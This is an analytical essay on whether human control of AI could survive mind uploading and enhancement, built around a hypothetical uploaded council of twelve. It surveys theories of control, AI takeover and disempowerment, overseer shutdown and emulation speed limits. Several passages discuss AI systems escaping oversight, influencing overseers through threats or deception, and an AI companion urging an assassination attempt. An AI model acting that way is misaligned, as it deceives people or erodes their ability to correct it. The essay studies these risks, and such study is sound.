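# Human control after uploading and enhancement: whether it can survive, and what would count as humans remaining in control

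## What would it mean to upload or enhance a human mind, and why does control come into it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular human brain into a computer, as a model detailed enough to think, learn and behave as the person would. An upload is a person who exists as a running model of this kind, and the word also means the act of making one. Enhancement is a broader term for raising someone's mental abilities beyond the present human range, through genes, drugs, implants or changes to an upload's software. Nobody has uploaded a person. According to the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal as of 2026 is of a worm, and the simulated worm cannot learn.

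Uploading and enhancement come up in discussions of artificial intelligence because many researchers expect machines to think far better than people do, which would make them hard to supervise. One proposed solution is for people to become as capable as the machines. Whether that could work is a separate question from whether the result would still be human control, though the two are easy to confuse.

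### Scanning, translating and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that later work still builds on, divides uploading into three steps: scan the brain, translate the scan into a model, and run the model.

Scanning would probably kill the patient or be done after death. In the standard proposal, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice under a microscope. Most of the experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap thought the images would need to resolve details about 5 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes two gentler versions. In one, tiny devices learn to imitate a single neuron, take its place and move on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. In the other, a future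 scanner reads the whole brain without harming it. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that either would come first. No harmless scanner comes near the necessary resolution, and any technology that could replace neurons in a living brain could more easily take apart a dead one.

The translation step turns a huge number of images into a working model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and estimates each neuron's cell type and the strength of its connections. This information is not enough to run the model. The 2026 memo compares a scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, which are useless without the procedure that runs on them. For a brain, that procedure includes the fast rules by which a neuron responds to its inputs from one millisecond to the next, and the update rules by which experience changes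 neurons and their connections over minutes to years. With the fast rules alone, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

Running the model takes a very large computer, a simulated body and perhaps a simulated place for the body to be.

None of this requires anyone to know how a brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules they follow, is nearly enough, and that thinking will emerge when the parts run together. They acknowledge that this assumes a level of detail below which the finer workings stop mattering, just as someone who only wants to reproduce a chip's logic can ignore its electronics. If brains have no such level, emulation is infeasible. If they do, engineers could run a person long before they have any idea how to improve one, because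 copying a mind takes little theory of how minds work compared with making it think better.

### One person's brain, or just a brain

An emulation differs from a simulation in how it gets its results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions well enough to fool a reader, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. By this standard, a chatbot trained on a dead politician's speeches is a simulation.

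Emulating a human brain also differs from emulating a particular person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the criteria for success. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do, but it doesn't reproduce any particular person. An individual emulation ranks higher because its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain, and it keeps most of the person's memories and skills. In the limiting case, old friends could not tell its answers from the original's. The highest criteria are whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person, questions that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap leaves to philosophers. Emulation could also succeed only in part. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book, mentions copies that can do some human tasks but are alien in other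 respects.

A generic emulation would be a great success for most scientific purposes, but it would be nearly useless for keeping humans in control, because the plan's whole appeal is that power stays with people whom others already know and have some reason to trust.

### Other routes to a better mind

Genetic selection means choosing the embryo whose genes predict the highest ability, and genetic editing means rewriting the genes directly. Either way, the enhanced person has to grow up first. Brain implants connect neurons to a computer through electrodes, in the hope that the two will eventually work as one mind. Uploading doesn't enhance a mind by itself, since a faithful copy has the same abilities as the original, but it makes the mind much easier to change. Because an upload's brain is software, engineers could alter it, keep the earlier version, and make as many copies as the hardware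 allows.

### What superintelligence means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought. Chalmers requires a mind at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Bostrom's definition covers enhanced humans as well as machines.

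Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster. In a passage from his book reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he writes that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A dropped teacup would seem to it to take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times the speed of a brain, it would do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

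A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds organised into a group that far outperforms any existing one. The chapter summary *Superintelligence 5* explains that such a group does best on problems that divide into parts, and that it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks better, in that it can do things humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things other animals cannot.

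In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished faster minds from better ones by asking whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce one human insight. He called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and thought the strong kind profoundly different. Bostrom gives the difference less weight, and holds that each of the three forms, speed, numbers and quality, could eventually build the others. Faster hardware gives uploads speed and copying gives them numbers, but improving their quality requires somebody to change how the mind works.

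### Where the idea came from

In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined brains whose cells were replaced one by one with synthetic parts. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the worry about control in 1965. He argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would build a better machine, which would build a still better one. Good called the first such machine the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers left out this condition when he quoted the sentence in 2010.

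The roboticist Hans Moravec brought uploading to a wide audience in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, which describes software replacing a conscious person's brain neuron by neuron. Vinge then joined the two lines of thought in a paper for a NASA symposium, which lists four ways superhuman minds might arise: computers that wake up, networks that wake up along with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge suspected that building on human minds would be easier than starting from nothing. Vinge had also hoped it would be clearly safer, but had given up that hope by the end of the paper.

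Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap replaced speculation about uploading with a list of scanning resolutions, computing requirements and untested assumptions. Bostrom's 2014 book treated uploading as one of several paths to superintelligence, along with AI, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations.

### The hope and the doubt

Chalmers explains why people might want to upload or enhance their minds. Once machines are much more intelligent than humans, people seem to have four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. Isolation means living apart from the machines and from whatever they achieve. Inferiority means sharing a world with minds that run far faster, which may not be workable and would in any case make human lives less significant. Integration, the option Chalmers prefers, means humans become superintelligent themselves.

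Other versions differ in ambition, but in all of them humans stay in charge by keeping up with AI. FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin AI may surpass humans as the apex species* (2023) reports a modest version. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that brain–computer interfaces would cut the delay between human and machine from seconds to milliseconds and so leave people some "meaningful agency" over the world. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a more ambitious version, in which an upload raises its own intelligence and then somehow stops AI from killing everyone. The post opposes the research, though, on the grounds that a half-finished project would mostly help the people building AI.

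Whoever keeps up with machines may no longer be us. Chalmers concedes that matching their speed and capacity will probably mean giving up the biological brain. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), a summary of a workshop held by the pro-emulation Carboncopies Foundation, records an objection from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, that little could have been done to help horses stay competitive with cars. A horse modified enough to keep up would arguably no longer be much like a horse. Tallinn also asked what happens if an upload can gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity. If such trades exist, the uploads most willing to make them will tend to be the ones that keep up.

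This doubt is strongest if the technology works as intended, because whatever lets a person keep up with the machines also changes that person.

### A council of twelve

Suppose a country puts its most powerful AI systems under an elected council of twelve, who serve four-year terms. The councillors are capable but otherwise ordinary people, and they soon find that they cannot follow what the systems are doing, so they agree to become uploads. Technicians scan their brains, build an emulation of each councillor, and run all twelve at 100 times human speed. (This figure is the speed-up factor, the number of subjective hours an upload lives through in one hour of clock time.) Engineers then alter the emulations in steps, so that the councillors think better as well as faster. An early step might enlarge their working memory. Later steps change how they reason, in ways that an unaltered person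 would struggle to describe.

A factor of 100 is much smaller than the speedups in Bostrom's examples, though well above the 2026 memo's estimate of about five for a human emulation. At that speed, the council members experience a four-year term as 400 years. To them, a voter's one-minute question takes an hour and forty minutes, and a three-week election campaign lasts nearly six years.

Is this human control? The question covers three relations, and the answer can differ from one to the next.

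The plan was designed for the relation between enhanced people and AI, where the question is whether the council, once sped up and altered, can direct the systems it supervises. That depends mainly on ability and timing, and most of the hopeful arguments address only this question.

The next relation is between unenhanced people, meaning biological humans with roughly today's abilities, and enhanced ones. Here the question is whether the voters can still understand the council they chose, refuse it something, or remove it. One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals creates a "rather sinister elite", and the Carboncopies workshop opened with the possibility that a lone upload with bad intentions might become a kind of god. Vinge's best case for those who stay unaltered is benign treatment, perhaps including the appearance of being masters,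 which a council could easily give its voters.

The last relation is between enhanced people and their earlier selves. Even if the voters are content and the AI systems obey, a councillor who has been altered ten times may be pursuing aims that the person who stood for election neither held nor would have accepted on reflection. This could happen without any tampering. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling a mind could have with "the soul that it was originally" once it had grown great enough, and left the question open.

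A council could control the AI systems but ignore the voters, or serve the voters faithfully but lose control of the AI. These aims conflict, because each alteration that helps the councillors keep up with the AI also makes them harder for the voters to understand and less like the twelve people who won the election. The voters could forbid further alterations, but the council would then face AI systems that keep improving.

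## What is it to be in control?

A voter who asks whether the twelve councillors are in control may be asking whether the councillors can get the AI systems to obey, and can stop them if they don't. Or the voter may be asking whether anyone, councillor or voter, still has a say in how their own lives and their country turn out. People often treat these as the same question, since losing control of the machines looks like the obvious way to lose control of everything else.

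Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on AI warn about losing control without first establishing what control is. In most of the definitions they review, humans lose control when an AI system escapes human oversight. Chin and colleagues start instead from what people want to be able to do. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook. People could in principle lose control over the things they care about without any AI system taking over, or keep it without directly controlling the AI.

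### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of states any of which would satisfy them. The definition excludes travelling faster than light, which is not attainable, and winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably without cheating. It also excludes the sunrise, which would happen anyway.

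Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach them a system. The same people can be both, as when the United States decided to put a man on the moon and then did much of the work itself. They deliberately leave open what an entity is made of. A person, a company and a sufficiently goal-directed AI all qualify, so an upload would too. We can therefore work out whether the council is in control without first settling whether its members are still human, but finding that it is in control would be no evidence that *humans* are.

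One of the four things an entity needs to be in control is the ability to keep setting goals and to replace those that fail. Goals form a hierarchy. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can abandon the route to save the flight, or abandon the flight to save the holiday, but a tourist who refuses to change route may lose all three. Chin and colleagues call the highest goals ideals, and these explain why someone has the lower ones. An entity can lose the ability to set goals and still exist, as a deadlocked parliament does. If a council of twelve running at 100 times human speed splits six against six, a week-long deadlock lasts nearly two years for its members.

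The entity also needs a working control loop, in which it senses its surroundings, decides, acts, and then senses again. Speed helps the council decide, but it helps much less with sensing and acting, because information arrives and orders take effect at the outside world's pace. Monthly unemployment figures would reach the councillors about once every eight years of their time, and they would wait more than three months for a civil servant to finish a day's work. Deciding well also requires a good model of what one is trying to control, a principle that Chin and colleagues take from the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. Before they uploaded, the councillors had no such model of the AI systems.

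Ashby also introduced requisite variety, which means having enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances the environment produces. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. Unused capacity doesn't count. If the owner has set the boiler never to run at full power, the house will still get cold. Small disturbances can also overwhelm an entity if there are enough of them, as when an air defence that could shoot down any one missile faces a thousand. The engineers who speed up and alter the council are trying to add variety. But at 100 times human speed, twelve people can put in at most the working hours of 1,200, and the country's data centres may be running far more copies of its AI systems than that.

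Finally, if the system contains people or machines with goals of their own, those goals have to be sufficiently aligned with the entity's, though they don't have to be identical. A delivery company can tolerate a driver who dislikes its expansion plans, as long as the parcels arrive. If the driver steals the truck, the company is no longer in control of it. Similarly, the AI systems' goals have to be sufficiently aligned with the council's, and the council's with the voters'.

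Capacity and alignment tend to trade off against each other. A driver with more discretion can cope with more surprises but has more ways to let the company down, while rules that keep drivers in line also limit what they can do about a closed road. The voters face the same trade-off each time the council asks for another alteration. Chin and colleagues add that when an entity gains capacity, its goals often change as well, because things it never thought of wanting come within reach. Their example is personal wealth, which changes what people want without anyone tampering with them. This matters more for uploads than for drivers. If Chin and colleagues are right about wealth, we should expect the councillors' goals to change even if the engineers change only their abilities.

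So control always belongs to someone in particular, at a particular level. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling every sheep. The captain of the *Titanic* lost the ship and his life, while the surviving passengers lost their luggage and their schedule but kept their higher-level goals of staying alive and reaching America. We can't answer "Are humans in control?" without specifying which humans, and what they control. The council might manage the electricity grid from minute to minute while the voters control only who sits on the council. Chin and colleagues treat elections as part of a democracy's capacity to correct its own mistakes, and they suggest that a society might no longer count as democratic if its elections were too far apart or it had no way to remove dangerous leaders mid-term. By that standard, four years between elections seems fine for ordinary politicians,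 but much less clearly so for leaders who experience those four years as 400.

Someone can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. The voters and the council, for example, could both lose it in the same week if events moved faster than they could respond.

### Levers on a machine

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, addresses the narrower question of control over an AI system. He thinks human control is meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency.

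Control differs from alignment. An aligned system does what people want, but they may have no way to make it do anything else. Aguirre complains that people often confuse the two, and argues that superintelligence would put real control essentially out of reach. People trying to control it would be opposing a system faster and more strategic than they are. Even if it were perfectly aligned, the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would leave control "either impossible or meaningless". Aguirre compares this to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. Competition would also push developers to skimp on whatever controls existed.

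Enhancement is meant to close that gap from the human side by improving comprehension, one of the five properties on Aguirre's list. The unenhanced councillors may well have had an off switch and a power of veto, but without comprehension they couldn't tell when to use either. An enhanced councillor who understands the systems can put the other four properties to use.

The list raises a moral problem when it is applied to the voters' control over the councillors. Voters who could rewrite a councillor's goals, or switch a councillor off, would have much of what Aguirre asks for, but they would also own a person. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who notes that self-control is usually good but that control over other people can amount to slavery. This problem was mostly theoretical when nobody could directly edit a politician's goals or pause a politician overnight, but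 with an upload, engineers could at least try. So the voters can't simply demand the same control over the council that the council has over the machines, and Aguirre, who is writing about AI, doesn't need to say what they should demand instead.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, prompted by the debate over autonomous weapons, proposed a less hands-on standard in 2018 with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for its effects. A weapon could be under meaningful human control even though no human approves each shot,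 provided it holds fire whenever its commanders have good reason for it to, and one of them understands it and can answer for it.

Because researchers have since extended the idea of meaningful human control in many different directions, Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, proposes shared operating principles to unify them. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, also starts from the military case and argues that people can keep both control and responsibility if they use such machines as "will-extending" systems.

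Under the tracking condition, the council controls its AI systems if they would act differently whenever the councillors had good reason to want them to. Enhancement mostly helps with tracing, which requires a human being who understands the systems well enough to answer for them. An enhanced councillor might have that understanding, but wouldn't meet the requirement if the alterations had made them something other than human. Even if the councillor is still human, voters may be unable to judge whether the councillor's answers are any good.

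### Power over people, and over the future

The most useful distinctions about control over one's own life and over the future come from *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024). Bales, a philosopher, notes that people who predict an AI takeover focus mostly on whether AI systems would gain power and very little on what humans would lose. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss.

Domination means that someone else has illegitimate power over you. Power over a person is roughly the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. It isn't always bad. For example, a good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Power plausibly becomes illegitimate when the holder could use it against your interests, or without responding to them. On one view, based on the idea of freedom as non-domination, you are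 dominated even if nobody ever uses the power, though Bales concentrates on power that people do use.

Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that matter to you. Humanity as a whole is disenfranchised when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement is very strict. If one human dictator decided everything on a whim, humanity would not count as disenfranchised, because a human would still play the central role.

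The voters could easily suffer one of these losses without the others. A benevolent council might make them richer and healthier than any people in history, so they would not be incapacitated. They might still be dominated if the election had become a formality and the council could ignore them whenever it liked. Whether humanity would be disenfranchised depends on whether the councillors count as human, a question Bales had no reason to discuss in a paper about AI. If they do, humanity keeps its influence even when billions of unenhanced people have none. If they don't, humanity could lose its influence at, say, the tenth alteration, even though nobody seized power and the same twelve councillors remained in office.

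### The woman who wants whatever is happening

Suppose engineers rewire a woman's brain so that she wants whatever is already happening. She wants rain when it rains, and a smaller salary when her employer cuts her pay. All her goals are met, but few people would say she is in control of her life.

Chin and colleagues include a clause that rules out her case as described. The rain would have fallen anyway, so it was a foregone conclusion, and wanting it shows no more control than wanting the sun to rise. But they added the clause to deal with sunrises, and it doesn't cover a slightly different case. Suppose the engineers rewire her to want to complete whatever task someone hands her in the morning. The tasks are hard, and nobody else will do them. She makes plans, checks her results, switches methods when one fails, and reliably finishes by evening. Her success is not a foregone conclusion,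 and she seems to meet all of Chin and colleagues' conditions for control over these tasks.

I think most readers would immediately object that the person handing out the tasks sets these goals, not her. But Chin and colleagues can't easily make this objection, because they require so little for someone to count as setting a goal.

 

On their account, a goal can be vague, unspoken or inferred from behaviour by an observer, and they accept that people may never have consciously chosen the beliefs and values behind their goals. This is sensible for discussing the goals of a company, or of mathematics as a field, but it makes it very hard to say why the woman's wants are not her own.

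Chin and colleagues do discuss people somewhat like her. They consider how goals shift under outside influence, and radicalisation is one of their main examples. In 2021 a 19-year-old named Jaswant Singh Chail, urged on by an AI companion called Sarai, approached the Queen's residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Chin and colleagues describe people who come to want things they would not have endorsed beforehand, and who experience the change as an authentic preference. They argue that such a person's lower-level goals no longer serve the higher-level ones. For example, someone may still want a fair and peaceful society but have taken up aims that work against it.

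This diagnosis works only if the rewiring stops partway up the hierarchy. If it reaches the ideals at the top, the woman's goals all fit together, because none of her old ideals remain to conflict with the new goals. Thorough rewiring therefore passes a test that partial rewiring fails, even though thorough rewiring should be less likely to pass.

Aguirre's five properties describe what people can do to a machine, so rewiring the person who operates it can leave all five in place. A woman rewired in this way can still read the system's plans, and her shutdown button still works, but she will never want to press it. Engineers usually try to achieve alignment by fitting the machine to the person. If they rewire the person instead, anyone who measures only how well the two match will still find a perfect match.

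The tracking condition handles the original story better. A system that tracked the woman's reasons would behave differently if her reasons were different, but in the story her wants follow events that would have gone ahead regardless. But suppose someone rewrites a councillor's wants once and never interferes again, and AI systems faithfully obey her from then on. If she wanted something else, they would do something else. Anyone who traces the results back will find a person who understands the systems and takes responsibility for them.

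Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could have drawn a reply from the theory of moral responsibility they built on, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind a person's decisions be that person's own, partly to deal with brainwashing and similar cases. Tracing adapts this requirement to machines by connecting a machine's behaviour to a human being, but it doesn't require that the human being's mind still be her own.

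Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) comes closest to setting a condition on the controller. It studies AI systems that a human can shut down, and its aim is for the system to follow its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. An overseer is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever it is needed, which depends on expected utility. A woman who is happy with everything would never request shutdown, but she still counts as vigilant if expected utility means how well things go by her present values. To catch the rewiring, somebody would have to keep a record of what she used to want and judge the outcomes by that. Carey and Everitt worry mainly about threats, deception and withheld information, all of which can work on an overseer whose values stay the same.

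Bales notes in a footnote that one way to exercise power over people is to shape their beliefs and preferences to suit your interests, and that AI systems might steer civilisation indirectly by doing this to humans. Bales sets the problem aside, saying that this would not be disenfranchisement, although it raises similar issues. Domination seems to describe the rewired woman's case better, since whoever rewired her got her to do things she otherwise wouldn't have done. But domination requires someone who dominates, and the council may have no such person. The councillors agreed to every alteration and the engineers meant well. Any change in the councillors' aims could be a side effect that nobody planned or even noticed.

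All of these accounts are easier to apply when the controller, the person or group whose goals are set and carried out, stays the same. When ordinary politicians supervise AI, the machines change but the politicians stay roughly the same, so it makes sense to treat the controller as fixed and measure what they can do. Enhancement changes the controller too, so an enhanced politician may do well on that measure but no longer be the person the voters elected.

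*Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats control as always belonging to somebody in particular. One could try to repair its account by saying that the councillor who won the election and the councillor after ten alterations should perhaps count as different entities. Then the earlier one has lost control and the later one has gained it, which seems a fair description of what happened to the rewired woman. But most people at fifty also want things they didn't want at twenty, and hardly anyone thinks that the fifty-year-old has usurped the twenty-year-old's life. The repair therefore needs a way to tell legitimate change from rewiring, and philosophers have proposed several tests.

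Such a test would be hard to apply to the council from outside. Suppose one councillor comes to oppose prisons after forty years of reading and argument, and another comes to oppose them because an engineer adjusted a setting. Both can command the AI systems equally well and defend the new view with conviction. Forty years at the council's speed take less than five months of ordinary time, so the two changes would look about equally sudden to voters.

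## How far is a sped-up human mind from artificial superintelligence?

A councillor running at 100 times human speed gets more than three months of thinking time for each day that passes outside. That helps a lot if they have to read a long report by tomorrow. But they have the same abilities as before, and will still misunderstand the same paragraphs. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so on his account a mind that only runs faster is not more intelligent.

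Much of the hope for uploads rests on speed, because engineers might be able to provide it without knowing how the brain works.

### What speed alone buys

How much sooner a project finishes depends on how much of it consists of thinking. Let S be the speed-up factor, and let p be the share of the project that must wait for the physical world. The project as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

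1/(p + (1 − p)/S)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project would take ordinary scientists 1,000 days, including 100 days of waiting for cells to grow and equipment to arrive, so p is 10%. Scientists running at 1,000 times human speed would get through the 900 days of thinking in about 22 hours. They would still wait 100 days, so the project would take nearly 101 days and finish only about 10 times faster. If just 10 of the 1,000 days were waiting (p = 1%), the project would take about 11 days and finish about 91 times faster.

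| Speed-up factor | 1% waiting | 10% waiting | 50% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 times faster | 3.6 times faster | 1.7 times faster |
| 100 | 50 times faster | 9.2 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| 1,000 | 91 times faster | 9.9 times faster | 2.0 times faster |

If a fraction p of the work is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/p. When a tenth of the work is waiting, going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed raises the overall speedup only from about 9.2 to 9.9 times.

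The share of work that faster thinking can't speed up, p, is close to zero in pure mathematics and much higher in laboratory biology. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on it, however clever the experimenter is. Governing is probably closer to biology, because a council spends much of its time waiting for other people.

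The value of p isn't completely fixed. Scientists running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a 100-day wait as 274 years, which is plenty of time to work out which experiment to do next, so they might need far fewer experiments. But there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from existing data, and after that they have to wait for more.

The same arithmetic undermines an argument for a "speed explosion", which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on those computers themselves, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids infinite speed, but thinks speed might still reach the physical limit. The total is four years only if p is zero. If each new generation of chips also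 takes three months to manufacture, a hundred doublings take at least 25 years, however fast the engineers think.

### How fast an emulation could run

Older writing about uploads tends to assume speed-up factors of 100, 1,000 or more. The 2026 memo estimates a factor of about five, based on current hardware.

The memo assumes a brain with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and uses a fairly detailed model in which each neuron has five electrical compartments. Updating the whole model 10,000 times a second takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second, nearly all of them for synapses. The arithmetic alone would need about 200,000 H100s, a type of chip that AI companies use in large numbers. Moving the data in and out of memory raises the number to between 400,000 and a million.

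Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so more than 99.9% of the synapse updates happen when no signal has arrived. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times more efficient.

It would not reduce the memory required, because the computer has to keep every synapse's strength in fast memory, even when the synapse is idle. The memo puts the total at 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and the central estimate is that an emulation would need 20,000 of them, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. Since 20,000 chips hold only 1.6 petabytes, that estimate also depends on deleting a large share of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that an emulated brain would still work properly after that.

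The length of a time step limits how fast the simulation can run. The simulation moves the whole brain forward by 0.1 milliseconds at a time, and every chip must finish its share of the calculation and exchange signals with the others before the next step can begin. The chips have 100 microseconds for each step at human speed and 20 at five times human speed. With 20,000 chips, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs around 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves 9 of the 20 microseconds for communication. At ten times human speed, the whole step lasts 10 microseconds, so the chips cannot finish the calculation. At 100 times, the step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return.

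Even running at five times human speed is a projection. In the largest simulation the memo cites, from 2024, researchers ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of human speed. A simulation at five times human speed would have to run 600 times faster and use more detailed neurons.

At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation costs about $40,000 an hour. If it runs at five times human speed, each hour of its thinking costs $8,000, compared with roughly $200 for a senior professional. The memo concludes that uploads would be far too expensive as a workforce. Cost is less of an obstacle for a small group in charge. Our council of twelve would cost about $4.2 billion a year to run, which a rich country could afford. The lower speed matters more to the council than the cost. At five times human speed, a four-year term would feel like 20 years instead of 400, and each councillor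 could do five days of thinking per day, while the AI systems they supervise would not be limited to that speed.

### Which of these limits would last

The price and the number of chips are both based on present hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues note that El Capitan, an existing supercomputer, has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, which would be enough to hold the memo's emulation.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, but the rate at which chips can exchange data has grown only 1.4-fold. At that pace, the 20-fold improvement needed to go from a speed-up of five to a speed-up of 100 would take about 18 years. Communication is also limited by the delay before a message arrives, which has a permanent lower bound because light travels only 300 metres in a microsecond. If every chip had to send a message and get a reply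 within each step, a machine running at 100 times human speed could be at most 150 metres across, and one running at 1,000 times could be at most 15 metres across.

This bound restricts the size of the computer more than the speed of the mind, since a dense enough machine would satisfy it. The 0.1-millisecond step may also be stricter than necessary, because it is partly a choice about accuracy. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so chips that simulate distant regions might not need to exchange data at every step. Another option is neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the brain's layout and does work only when a signal arrives. One such system, Intel's Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, but a human brain has over 1,300 times as many synapses.

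The largest uncertainty is how much of the brain's detail a faithful emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power required ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. At the low end, about fifteen H100s could do the arithmetic, though storing the emulated brain would take thousands of them. At the high end, no foreseeable computer could run an emulation at all, let alone a fast one.

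Engineers might also shrink an emulation by training a smaller neural network to imitate it, a method called distillation. The memo's guess is that this could work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, with much less confidence that it could work for how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. A distilled councillor might therefore be fast and cheap to run, but resemble the language model trained on a diary more than the person who wrote the diary.

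Nothing known rules out a council running at 100 times human speed, but it would need hardware, or a much simpler model of the brain, that doesn't exist yet.

### Thinking better

A person can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. An upload with a much larger working memory might see how forty parts of a plan fit together without writing any of them down. It might also inspect its own workings to find out why it made a decision, redesign those workings, or transfer what it has learned to its copies without having to teach them.

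An upload seems well suited to such changes. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum thread, points out that engineers could make any simulated neuron fire at will, adjust how strongly cells respond to a chemical, or insert new tissue without surgery. They could also run a great many experiments at little cost. The thread predicts that they would soon understand the brain well enough to improve it, and that uploads would quickly stop being human emulations.

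But being easy to change doesn't make a brain easy to improve. A brain has no standard slot for extra working memory, as a camera has for a memory card. The circuits that direct attention, make plans and store long-term memories all developed alongside a working memory of a certain size, and if engineers enlarged it, those circuits would receive more than they have ever had to handle. The engineers would then have to adjust those circuits too, along with whatever depends on them. Even if engineers found twenty changes that each worked alone, they could combine them in more than a million ways, and some combinations might do harm that no single change does.

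The memo gives some idea of how sensitive the brain is. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and a difference of one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Making someone much more intelligent is a far bigger intervention than either. (It may also change what they care about, which is a problem of its own.)

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest asking of any proposed enhancement why, if it would be so good for us, we haven't already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer. The first is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which made a bigger brain risky for hunter-gatherers who were short of food, but not for people who have plenty. The second is that evolution lacked the necessary tools. The third is that evolution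 favoured something we don't especially want, such as having as many children as possible. Where none of these answers fits, they advise caution. For instance, they are wary of drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

Uploads do unusually well on this test. An emulated brain needs no food, and the birth canal doesn't limit its size. Engineers can also keep a backup and undo a mistake, which evolution can't. But passing the test only shows that an improvement might exist, and simply adding neurons throughout the brain may not improve ability much. Bostrom and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and mental ability in humans, so differences in size account for only about 16% of the variation in ability.

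Testing also takes time. A fault in an altered mind might show up only after a year of ordinary life, which takes about ten weeks at five times human speed. Engineers can use copies to test many alterations at once, but each copy still has to live through the year.

The councillors would probably learn little at first from direct access to their own workings. They could look up the strength of any of their 170 trillion synapses, but that wouldn't explain why they distrust a particular minister. For that they would need a theory that connects synapses to thoughts, and emulation is attractive because it can succeed without one.

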